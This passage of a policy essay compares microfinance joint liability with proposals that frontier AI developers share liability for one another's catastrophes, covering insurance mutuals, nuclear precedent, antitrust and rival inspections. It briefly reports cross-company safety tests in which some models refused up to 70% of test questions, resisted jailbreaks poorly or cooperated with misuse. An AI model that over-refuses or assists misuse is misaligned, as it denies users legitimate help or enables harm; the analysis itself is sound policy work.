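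The Kolkata experiment supports part of their argument, because it found that relationships among borrowers can improve repayment without a shared debt. But it provides little evidence about whether borrowers trusted their lender, which was also at issue in Andhra Pradesh. The collapse there does not prove that trust was missing either. Once the state had intervened and politicians had told people not to pay, a borrower could reasonably doubt that she would ever get another loan from her lender, and might have stopped paying however much she trusted her neighbours. Grameen also suffered a wave of defaults after the 1998 flood, despite having built relationships for more than two decades.

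### Information, voluntary help and punishment

Peer pressure combines neighbours' knowledge of one another's problems with their ability to help and to punish. These three affect borrowers differently, and a lender can keep one while losing or discouraging another.

Information about partners seems most useful when it leads them to help each other. In Fischer's individual-liability games, partners gave each other an average of 5.83 rupees a round when they could see each other's results, compared with 2.42 when they couldn't. But in Lima, seeing a partner's choice after each round raised repayment by only one percentage point. On Leyte, members of centres without joint liability kept less careful track of missed payments, but default did not measurably rise. So it isn't safe to assume that borrowers who know more about each other will restrain one another, or that a lender loses much when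 they know a little less.

The evidence is better for voluntary help. When Fischer's players could not give each other money, 4.8% of them defaulted. The default rate fell to 2.8% when they could give each other money under individual liability, and to 1.4% when they could do so under joint liability. More than half of the drop therefore occurred without any duty to help. Under joint liability, players also gave more to partners who could already repay, so the duty to help did not drive out generosity. On Leyte, removing the guarantee had no significant effect on whether members said they had voluntarily helped someone repay, though they lent to one another less. But voluntary help was limited, and transfers in Fischer's games reached only about 14% of what full sharing would have required.

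Punishment is the hardest to assess. The Kolkata researchers couldn't separate fear of punishment from greater willingness to help, and the games left out deliberate default, which punishment is supposed to prevent. The field accounts establish that some borrowers suffered badly, but not how common this was or how much extra money the punishment brought in. Penalties fell at Leyte's converted centres, which is the closest there is to experimental evidence that shared liability makes neighbours harsher, but loan officers there took over some of the expulsions. A lender that drops joint liability may therefore also need to restrain its own staff, especially if their pay still depends on how much they collect.

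## Proposals to make frontier AI developers pay for one another's disasters

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like joint liability for these companies. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the customers of a bankrupt insurer. He doesn't mention microfinance in the paper or in a shorter summary, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*.

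### When a company can't pay

An AI system might help someone release an engineered virus or shut down a power grid. Friedman illustrates the possible cost with estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina's damage and $16 trillion for what COVID-19 cost the United States. A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof. Some of its victims go without compensation, and it has too little reason to be careful. A company with $100 billion loses all of it whether its disaster costs $100 billion or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm.

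The larger the disaster, the more developers are judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a $20 billion bill, roughly the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. But even the four giants together could not pay for a $16 trillion disaster. Friedman's rule would therefore help victims most after a disaster that the responsible developer could not pay for but the whole industry could.

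Trout thinks competition does more to make developers careless than their inability to pay for a catastrophe does. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The first company to build a much more capable system may win an enormous market, so a company that moves researchers and computing power to safety work could fall behind. Competition does encourage some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and a company that fixes the problem gains business. But customers are much less likely to reward a company for reducing a small chance of catastrophe.

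Friedman expects his rule to help with competition as well as compensation, because each developer would lose money if a rival had a disaster.

### How the bill would reach the other developers

Suppose developer A's model causes $300 billion of damage. A court must first find A liable under whatever law applies. Friedman's rule doesn't change that law, and he acknowledges that the rule would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

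A then pays until its resources run out. If that happens at $100 billion, the other developers owe the remaining $200 billion, in proportion to how risky each one is. Suppose there are three others, and a formula gives B a risk score of 5, C a score of 3 and D a score of 2. B pays $100 billion, C pays $60 billion and D pays $40 billion.

The scores are meant to reward caution. If C had halved its score before the disaster, it would owe about $35 billion instead of $60 billion. B and D would owe more, because the victims would still need $200 billion.

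Friedman suggests calculating a company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. He compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges American banks for deposit insurance, using a formula based on their finances and risk. But his examples measure a developer's size more than its care. A developer could lower its score by training a smaller model, but not by testing the same model more thoroughly. A better formula would have to include safety practices, and someone would have to inspect them.

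His two summaries don't cap what the other developers might owe, so B might be unable to pay its $100 billion.

Friedman also considers making the others pay before A has spent everything, because A might be close to an important safety discovery, or because its bankruptcy might let a less scrupulous company buy its technology and hire its staff. The law could make the others pay above a fixed sum, or once A had paid a set percentage of what it could afford. It could also let a public authority decide, or require A to spend everything first except in unusual cases.

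### What developers would gain from a safer rival

Friedman expects developers to monitor one another and agree on safety measures. They might share alignment tools, which detect or limit dangerous AI behaviour. A company now has little reason to develop such a tool for others, because rivals can copy it without paying.

In the example, suppose A has a 1% chance each year of causing its $300 billion disaster. B's share would be $100 billion, so B's expected cost would be $1 billion a year. If B had a tool that would halve that chance, giving it to A would save B an average of $500 million a year, compared with nothing if liability weren't shared. B would still have to weigh this saving against any commercial advantage the tool gave A.

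Developers might also agree on minimum safety practices and outside audits, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, he suggests that the law creating shared liability include an explicit antitrust exemption. Lawmakers would have to draft the exemption carefully, since an agreement to delay new models could reduce both danger and competition between the companies.

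The rule gives B a reason to watch A, but B would still need A's agreement to enter its offices, test its unreleased models or stop it from training a new one. Friedman thinks developers are better placed than regulators to find effective safety measures because they know more and can act faster. The lending literature provides some evidence on whether they would also use that knowledge to restrain one another.

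### Would A become more reckless?

Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is to make the responsible developer, A, exhaust its own resources before its rivals pay anything. A then loses $100 billion whether B, C and D pay the rest or the victims go uncompensated. Shared liability therefore doesn't directly weaken or strengthen A's reason to be careful, so any improvement in A's behaviour has to come from B, C and D.

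An earlier trigger would weaken A's incentive. If the others began paying once the damages passed $50 billion, A would keep $50 billion that it would otherwise have lost. Friedman proposes treating the others' payments as a loan that A must repay, and restricting A's access to government grants and to legal protections for firms that follow approved practices. He also relies on the risk formula, but that helps less here because A's score determines what A pays for other companies' disasters, not for its own.

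Friedman adds that AI developers' inability to pay full damages already creates moral hazard, and that the public now bears the cost. Shared liability would move that cost to the AI industry and give each developer more reason to press another to stop if it thought the other was becoming reckless. This is a good argument for making the industry pay instead of the victims, but a weaker argument that the industry would become safer, because one developer may be unable to influence another.

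### An insurer that can say no

Trout would give the job of controlling developers to an insurer, preferably an industry mutual owned by the companies it insures. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the growth of AI insurance, although he says the company did not fund this research.

An insurer can inspect a developer before covering it, charge more if its practices are dangerous, and require it to fix them. It can make the developer pay the first part of any loss and reject a claim if the developer has broken the policy's terms. If all this fails, it can refuse to renew the policy. Under Friedman's rule, by contrast, a developer would be liable for harm caused by its rivals even if it had warned that they were dangerous.

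Trout prefers a mutual because the companies that own it benefit when it prevents losses. They can share the results of safety research, and the insurer can borrow their engineers to understand the risks. He reports that most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. He expects the worst results from public compensation funds that charge everyone a flat rate, such as the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Friedman's risk formula could have some of the same weakness if it measured only size, though developer A would still have to spend its own money first.

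Developers are unlikely to set up such a mutual voluntarily, so Trout wants a law requiring the few companies at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. Unlike many ordinary policies, these could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A developer also could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large companies would otherwise insure themselves this way, and a subsidiary would be unlikely to restrain its parent.

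Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, or $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. He thinks they would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Governments could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the developers didn't.

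*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also recommends considering a mutual for frontier developers. People from insurance companies, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, though they don't all endorse every claim in it. The report calls for the mutual to be independent enough of any one member to act as a real check on the industry. Without that independence, developers that owned the only available insurer could shut out a competitor by refusing it cover.

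Friedman's rule could operate alongside a mutual insurer. He suggests that developers might form one to protect themselves against shared liability, as many large American law firms have done for claims against them. The mutual could offer basic cover to any developer that met minimum safety standards, and more to those that exceeded them. It would pay first, so the other developers would owe money only for damage above the insured amount.

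But refusing cover would do little to protect the other developers from a reckless rival unless the law required insurance. Suppose the mutual rejects A because A won't test its models properly. If insurance is compulsory, A has to improve, find another acceptable insurer or stop operating. If the law only makes developers share residual liability, A can carry on uninsured, and the others still owe money if it causes a disaster.

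It would also need to price a risk with little history. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could measure how risky each AI company is. In reply, Trout concedes the difficulty but thinks that even crude prices, based on the scale and use of a company's systems, could discourage excessive deployment.

An insurer may also reduce the damages its customers owe without making anyone safer. Under negligence law, a developer can often defend itself by showing that it followed the industry's normal practices. A mutual insurer covering the whole industry could therefore profit from keeping those practices lax. Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer owes damages even if it took reasonable care, because this rule makes preventing accidents more attractive than avoiding blame.

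### The nuclear industry's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act already requires American nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for a third layer above that. If an accident cost $5 billion, insurers would pay about $500 million and the operators would share the other $4.5 billion.

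The operators pay their share through a retrospective premium, which they owe only after an accident has used up the first layer. They must be able to pay the premium when it comes due, but they don't have to put billions into a fund in advance.

| | Friedman's rule | Mutual under Trout's mandate | Nuclear industry's shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who helps pay | Other frontier developers | Members, through their insurer | All reactor operators |
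| What determines each share | A risk formula | The insurer's assessment | Number of reactors |
| Maximum | None stated | Policy limit, perhaps $2 billion or more | About $13 billion in total |
| Can members refuse to cover a reckless company? | No | Yes, through the insurer | No |

Besides having this legal duty, nuclear operators are monitored by their insurers. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues consider critical to the industry's self-regulation. This monitoring makes it hard to tell how much the duty to pay for other operators has contributed to safety by itself.

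The shared layer is a precedent in that the law exists and the industry has accepted it, but it has never had to pay for an accident. Claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 stayed within the insurers' layer. The shared layer also has a fixed maximum, so an operator can plan for the risk much more easily than an AI developer could under Friedman's rule.

Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes borrowing another part of the nuclear system. The proposal would make AI developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, protect other companies from being sued and cap the damages. The cap would keep insurance affordable, and a company can't pay more than it has even without one. Liability can still be shared when victims can sue only one company, because the law can require other developers to help pay.

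### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no American law or bill appears to make AI developers pay for their rivals' catastrophes. There is no sign of such a rule abroad either, though the evidence there is much thinner. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary tort law, which covers negligence and other wrongful harm, largely governs frontier AI development for now.

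California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, said it focused more on transparency, whereas his earlier bill, SB 1047, had focused more on liability (quoted in a post published by the Institute for Law & AI).

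Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold the responsible developer liable. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and the businesses that use their systems (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. These proposals could strengthen the liability that Friedman's rule depends on, but they don't include his requirement that developers pay for a rival's disasters.

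An Illinois bill from February 2026, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from civil liability for some catastrophes, including ones that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). If a court could not hold the developer that caused a disaster liable, there would be no unpaid damages for other developers to share.

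Insurance proposals, such as Trout's mandate, aim to ensure that money is available to pay for a disaster. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer could buy either kind of protection without becoming liable for its rivals.

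Some AI proposals call for "joint and several liability", which is easy to confuse with Friedman's idea. Under this rule, victims can collect all their damages from any one of several responsible companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose the rule alongside strict liability for catastrophes, which include events that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage.

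The model bill applies joint liability only within a model's "chain of development". Suppose A trains a model and B, another frontier developer, modifies and releases it. If the modified model causes a catastrophe and B goes bankrupt, A could owe all the damages. A third developer, C, which had no part in developing the model, would owe nothing under the bill but would have to contribute under Friedman's rule.

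The model bill could make a company pay for a competitor that distilled the company's AI model, meaning that it trained a new model on the existing one's outputs. The bill's chain includes the developer of the original model, so if B distilled A's model and the result caused a catastrophe, A might have to pay B's share as well as its own. A could escape liability if its contribution was too remote to count as a cause, but the bill has no specific exception for a developer whose model was copied without permission.

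## What the lending evidence implies for shared liability among AI developers

Friedman's rule would give every AI developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Joint liability gave borrowers a similar reason to worry about their neighbours' loans, but borrowers could also choose their partners, see how their partners' businesses were doing and pressure anyone who wouldn't pay. AI developers mostly can't do these things. Nobody has tested shared liability among AI developers, so any lesson from lending is an inference, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

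### What a rival's safety is worth

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose five developers of equal size each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a court would certainly hold the developer that caused it liable. If one of them causes a disaster and can pay only $200 billion before its money runs out, the other four would owe the remaining $300 billion under Friedman's rule, or $75 billion each.

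If monitoring A would cut its risk by a tenth, the chance of a disaster would fall by 1 in 10,000 a year, and each party would save, on average, a ten-thousandth of what the disaster would cost it.

| Who pays | Cost of A's disaster | Average saving a year from monitoring A |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 billion | $20 million |
| Each of the other four | $75 billion | $7.5 million |
| The other four together | $300 billion | $30 million |
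| Everyone (total damage) | $500 billion | $50 million |

If monitoring A costs $20 million a year, the four payers would gain by splitting the bill, since each would pay $5 million and save $7.5 million. But if B does the work alone, it pays $20 million to save $7.5 million, while C, D and E save $7.5 million each without paying. Each of the four would therefore rather wait for another to do it. The same problem arises whenever monitoring costs between $7.5 million and $30 million.

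An agreement to take turns would need enforcing, because a developer that skipped its turn would save $20 million and add only $7.5 million to its own expected costs. The incentive to skip would be stronger in a larger group, a problem Stiglitz warned about among borrowers. With eleven equal developers, each of the ten payers would save only $3 million.

These sums are tiny for companies competing over a market that could become worth hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). But they grow with the danger. If A's annual risk were 1% and monitoring could halve it, each payer would save $375 million a year. A developer would therefore have good reason to monitor its rivals if it thinks they are dangerous, but almost none if it thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

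Compensation matters more than prevention in this example. The rule gives victims an extra $300 billion after a disaster, which averages $300 million a year, and prevents $50 million of damage a year. The two amounts are not equivalent, because compensation only moves a loss from victims to companies, but victims would get the money even if no developer ever looked at another's models.

The victims would not get all of it if the disaster also ruined the companies that have to pay. Suppose customers cancel their contracts and governments suspend the most advanced models, and B, C, D and E each fall in value from $100 billion to $25 billion as a result. If they hand over everything they have left, all five companies are bankrupt and the victims are still $200 billion short.

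In that case, the rule also gives B little extra reason to monitor A. Cutting A's risk by a tenth would save B $10 million a year, but $7.5 million of that comes from protecting B's own business, which B would want to do even without shared liability. The rule adds only the other $2.5 million. Trout compares the danger that one company's accident poses to the others' businesses to what happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and he expects each AI company to leave the others to pay for preventing it.

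Joint liability had the same weakness in a drought, when the neighbours who were supposed to cover a borrower's repayments had lost their own harvests too. AI developers' losses could also be closely linked. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce national income by several trillion dollars if it caused an economic slowdown.

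### Partners assigned by law

In Ghatak's theory, safe borrowers group together because borrowers can choose their partners. A law on shared liability would instead define a frontier developer, and every company that met the definition would belong to the group. B could not leave the group if A were careless, and A would not need anyone's approval to join. Friedman's rule therefore gets no benefit from peer screening.

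Letting developers choose their partners would defeat the rule's other purpose, which is to make sure victims are compensated. The safest companies would guarantee one another, leaving the most dangerous ones with equally risky partners or none, even though those are the companies for which victims most need a guarantee.

It is hard to say how much the loss of screening matters. The Leyte trial couldn't measure it, but results from Akhuwat and the Lima games suggest that choosing one's partners has a modest benefit.

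The Lima players also took more risks when a randomly assigned partner covered their failures. This is a reason to avoid the earlier triggers that Friedman considers, but this concern hardly applies if A has to spend all its own money first.

An industry mutual could restore some, but not all, of developers' freedom to choose whom they share liability with. Trout notes that the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of antitrust law but does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. Presumably it could still turn away one that failed a published safety standard.

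### What developers can see of one another

A village borrower could see whether her neighbour's tea stall had customers by walking past it. An AI developer can test another developer's models once they are on sale, but it can't ordinarily see the models the other developer is still training, how its staff use them, or how well it protects them from theft.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual inspection. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested two Claude models through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

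In the tests, the Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models invent facts. Anthropic also found several areas where OpenAI's models could improve, including how readily they cooperated with misuse, though OpenAI said it was already working on most of them.

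So rivals can find faults in each other's models, and these two did it without shared liability. But they examined only publicly available products. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better. It added that a model's behaviour in deliberately difficult tests does not directly represent its real-world behaviour. Deciding each developer's share of a $300 billion bill would require much better measurements.

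Closer inspection has been harder to arrange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to a further agreement to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, based on a second-hand summary, that they reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons.

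Ehsan suggests that such a deal is difficult because a company that lets a rival probe its models shows the rival what they can do and where they fail. The rival could also distil them. In the example, B gains $7.5 million a year if A becomes a tenth safer. A could lose far more than that if B learned its secrets, so it has good reason to refuse.

Outside evaluators could probably see more than a competitor could. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic promised them permanent access to its safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI made a similar commitment a few days later. But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies have sought significant control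 over what evaluators publish.

The companies feared that evaluators working inside one of them might take its secrets to another. Reuters reports that one proposed safeguard would stop these evaluators from working at another company at the same time. That would make shared liability harder to run, because an inspector who had seen all five developers would be the best person to compare their risks. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of these evaluations and the evaluators' independence.

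Friedman's rule could even give B a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Elon Musk has said that a company that released a model after a rival's warning would face enormous liability. Under negligence law, B's written warning could help victims prove that A had been careless, and B has to pay only if a court finds A liable.

Suppose a court would hold A liable half the time without a warning and 90% of the time with one. Without a warning, B's expected cost is $37.5 million a year. If B sends a warning and A's risk falls by a tenth, B's expected cost rises to about $61 million, even though everyone is safer. B would gain only if the warning cut A's risk by more than 44%. This problem follows from combining Friedman's rule with negligence law, and neither he nor the lending studies discuss it. Strict liability would largely remove it, because A would owe damages with or without the warning.

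### Restraining a rival

If B learns that A is about to release a dangerous model, it can complain to A, tell the government, publish what it knows or stop doing business with A. None of these necessarily stops the release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. OpenAI still launched GPT-5 that month. The dispute was commercial, but it suggests that losing a rival's services is a much weaker penalty than losing the goodwill of everyone in the village.

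Rivals also have different motives from neighbours. Irish cooperatives failed partly because neighbours were too kind to press one another. B would profit from any delay to A's next model, whether or not that model is dangerous. B may therefore be willing to accuse A, but others would have reason to doubt the accusation. If B and other competitors could also impose the penalty, they could use it to get rid of a company just because it was ahead of them.

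The opposite danger is that developers go easy on one another. If each has something to hide, all five may prefer lenient inspections, much as all the borrowers in a group could agree to accept one another's excuses. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep smaller ones out without making anyone much safer.

Antitrust law makes joint penalties even harder. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers sued those three companies and Anthropic, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down by itself. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow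 waiver" for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

The exemption Friedman suggests would face strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration was equally hostile.

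Developers may not need an antitrust exemption to inspect one another. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate new releases, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One noted that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Sharing test results is therefore probably legally safer than jointly punishing a company that ignores them, but shared liability requires someone who can impose that punishment.

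### What could take the place of the next loan

Grameen, BancoSol and Green Bank all gave up joint liability but kept the prospect of future loans as an incentive to repay. Licensing could work similarly if the government had to approve each new frontier model and could refuse a developer that had failed an inspection. Compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose if a developer had to renew its policy every year. The threat of being refused approval or insurance would affect A before a disaster, when it still had something to lose.

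Neither threat requires shared liability. The government could copy the classic Grameen model and suspend all five developers if A failed its inspection. B, C, D and E would have a powerful reason to restrain A, but four companies that did nothing wrong would have to stop work. The government would probably make exceptions, as many lenders did, and the developers would learn not to take the threat seriously.

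The threat to withdraw a developer's licence or insurance policy also loses its force if the developer can get another one elsewhere, just as a lender's threat to refuse future loans does when a defaulter can borrow from a competitor. A developer might move abroad, find a careless insurer or, unless the law forbade it, insure itself through its own pure captive insurer.

AI developers may also care less about future approvals than borrowers do about future loans. A market trader expects to need many more loans, but a developer that believes its next model will win most of the market may not worry much about getting permission for the one after that. This is speculative, but it suggests that a regulator should be able to stop a developer's current model as well as withhold approval for later ones.

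Bank workers learned every week who had paid, but the five developers in the example would together cause a disaster only about once in 200 years. The chance of no disaster in ten years is 95.1%, and it would rise only to 95.6% if monitoring cut every developer's risk by a tenth. A regulator who saw no disaster in ten years would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the monitoring had worked.

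Insurers can sometimes judge rare risks better than this suggests. Trout reports that by the 1970s American nuclear insurers had put the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000. But with a hundred reactors running, an event that frequent happens about every four years, so insurers can check their estimate fairly soon. Five AI developers that keep changing their models would give insurers far less data.

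Tests and smaller incidents would have to provide the regular information that lenders got from instalments. Trout notes that testing an AI system for weaknesses is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. These signals are useful only if they are related to catastrophic risk. A missed instalment was part of the debt the lender wanted to collect, but a model that resists jailbreaks may still be dangerous in other ways.

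### What supporters and sceptics can each claim

Supporters of shared liability can point out that joint liability made borrowers pay attention to one another. At Green Bank, members tracked missed payments less carefully after the guarantee ended. Engineers at rival developers understand an advanced AI model better than most other outsiders do, so even a modest increase in their attention could be valuable.

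Supporters of shared liability can also argue that the AI industry is more like Saath than Green Bank. Green Bank already collected its loans diligently, so joint liability had little room to improve repayment, whereas Saath had barely enforced its individual loans and improved a great deal under joint liability. If frontier developers face weak oversight, shared liability might make more difference to them than it did to Green Bank's borrowers on Leyte.

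The best argument for Friedman's rule is that it would compensate victims even if monitoring didn't work. Joint liability in microfinance moved losses from banks to poor women, but among AI developers it would move losses from victims to companies, which are usually richer.

Sceptics can reply that default at Green Bank still did not clearly rise, and that loan officers took over some of the neighbours' work. If paid staff could replace neighbours, professional inspectors might replace rival developers, and A would not have to show its secrets to a competitor. This is probably the most useful lesson from Leyte for AI policy, though the evidence comes from years without a crisis.

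Cautious developers would also pay heavily. With equal shares, B's expected bill for its four rivals' disasters is $300 million a year, even if B has eliminated all risk from its own models. A risk formula would lower that bill only if it accounted for B's precautions. A new company might decide not to enter the market, much as some reliable women on Leyte seem to have avoided joint liability.

Saath's record is less helpful to supporters than it appears, because Saath changed much else at the same time and its officers could collect a missed payment from the rest of the group. B has no such power over A. On balance, the lending evidence gives some reason to expect developers who share liability to watch one another more closely, but much less reason to expect them to prevent a catastrophe. It has no bearing on the case for compensation, which depends mainly on whether the other companies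 could pay.

### Conditions for a workable rule

Developers should pay for inspection together, and the inspectors should not work for a competitor. If inspecting each of the five developers costs $20 million a year, each developer's share is $20 million. If the inspections cut every developer's risk by a tenth, each saves an average of $50 million: $20 million from its own lower risk and $7.5 million from the lower risk of each of its four rivals. A compulsory levy would stop any developer from leaving the others to pay. The evidence that paid staff can replace neighbours comes from Leyte, and American nuclear insurers already employ engineers to inspect reactors. The dispute over what evaluators may publish is a reason to settle their access and independence by law.

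The inspectors' findings need to have consequences before a disaster. A regulator or an industry mutual should be able to refuse A a licence or insurance, and A should be able to appeal, because its competitors may have helped bring the case. The lending evidence for early penalties is fairly good. The Pakistani lender that had frequent defaults under joint liability almost eliminated them once it strictly punished late payment. Studies of small loans cannot show whether a government would stop a leading AI company, which is a political question.

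The law should limit how much each developer can owe. Stiglitz's proof that borrowers gain from joint liability applies only when that liability is small, and the nuclear industry's shared layer has a fixed maximum. A limit would also make one company's disaster less likely to bankrupt the safer ones. But it would leave more victims unpaid. If each of the four companies could owe no more than $20 billion, they would contribute $80 billion instead of $300 billion, leaving victims $220 billion short.

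Some of the money should therefore come from outside the AI industry. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds and a government backstop for the largest losses. Lenders' experience with droughts and floods supports this, because developers' guarantees are worth less the more likely they are to get into financial trouble at the same time.

A developer should not lose money by warning about a rival. Strict liability for catastrophes would be the simplest protection, and the law could also let developers report dangers confidentially to the inspectors. The main support for this is the worked example, not the lending evidence. Trout describes some related evidence from cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers prevented investigators from sharing findings with the policyholder in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

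Finally, lawmakers should introduce inspection some time before shared liability, so that the effects of each can be told apart. Grameen changed so many rules at once that nobody could tell what effect ending joint liability had. There are too few AI developers for a randomised trial, but a regulator could record how long each developer took to fix the faults that inspectors found, and see whether they fixed them faster once their rivals shared the liability.
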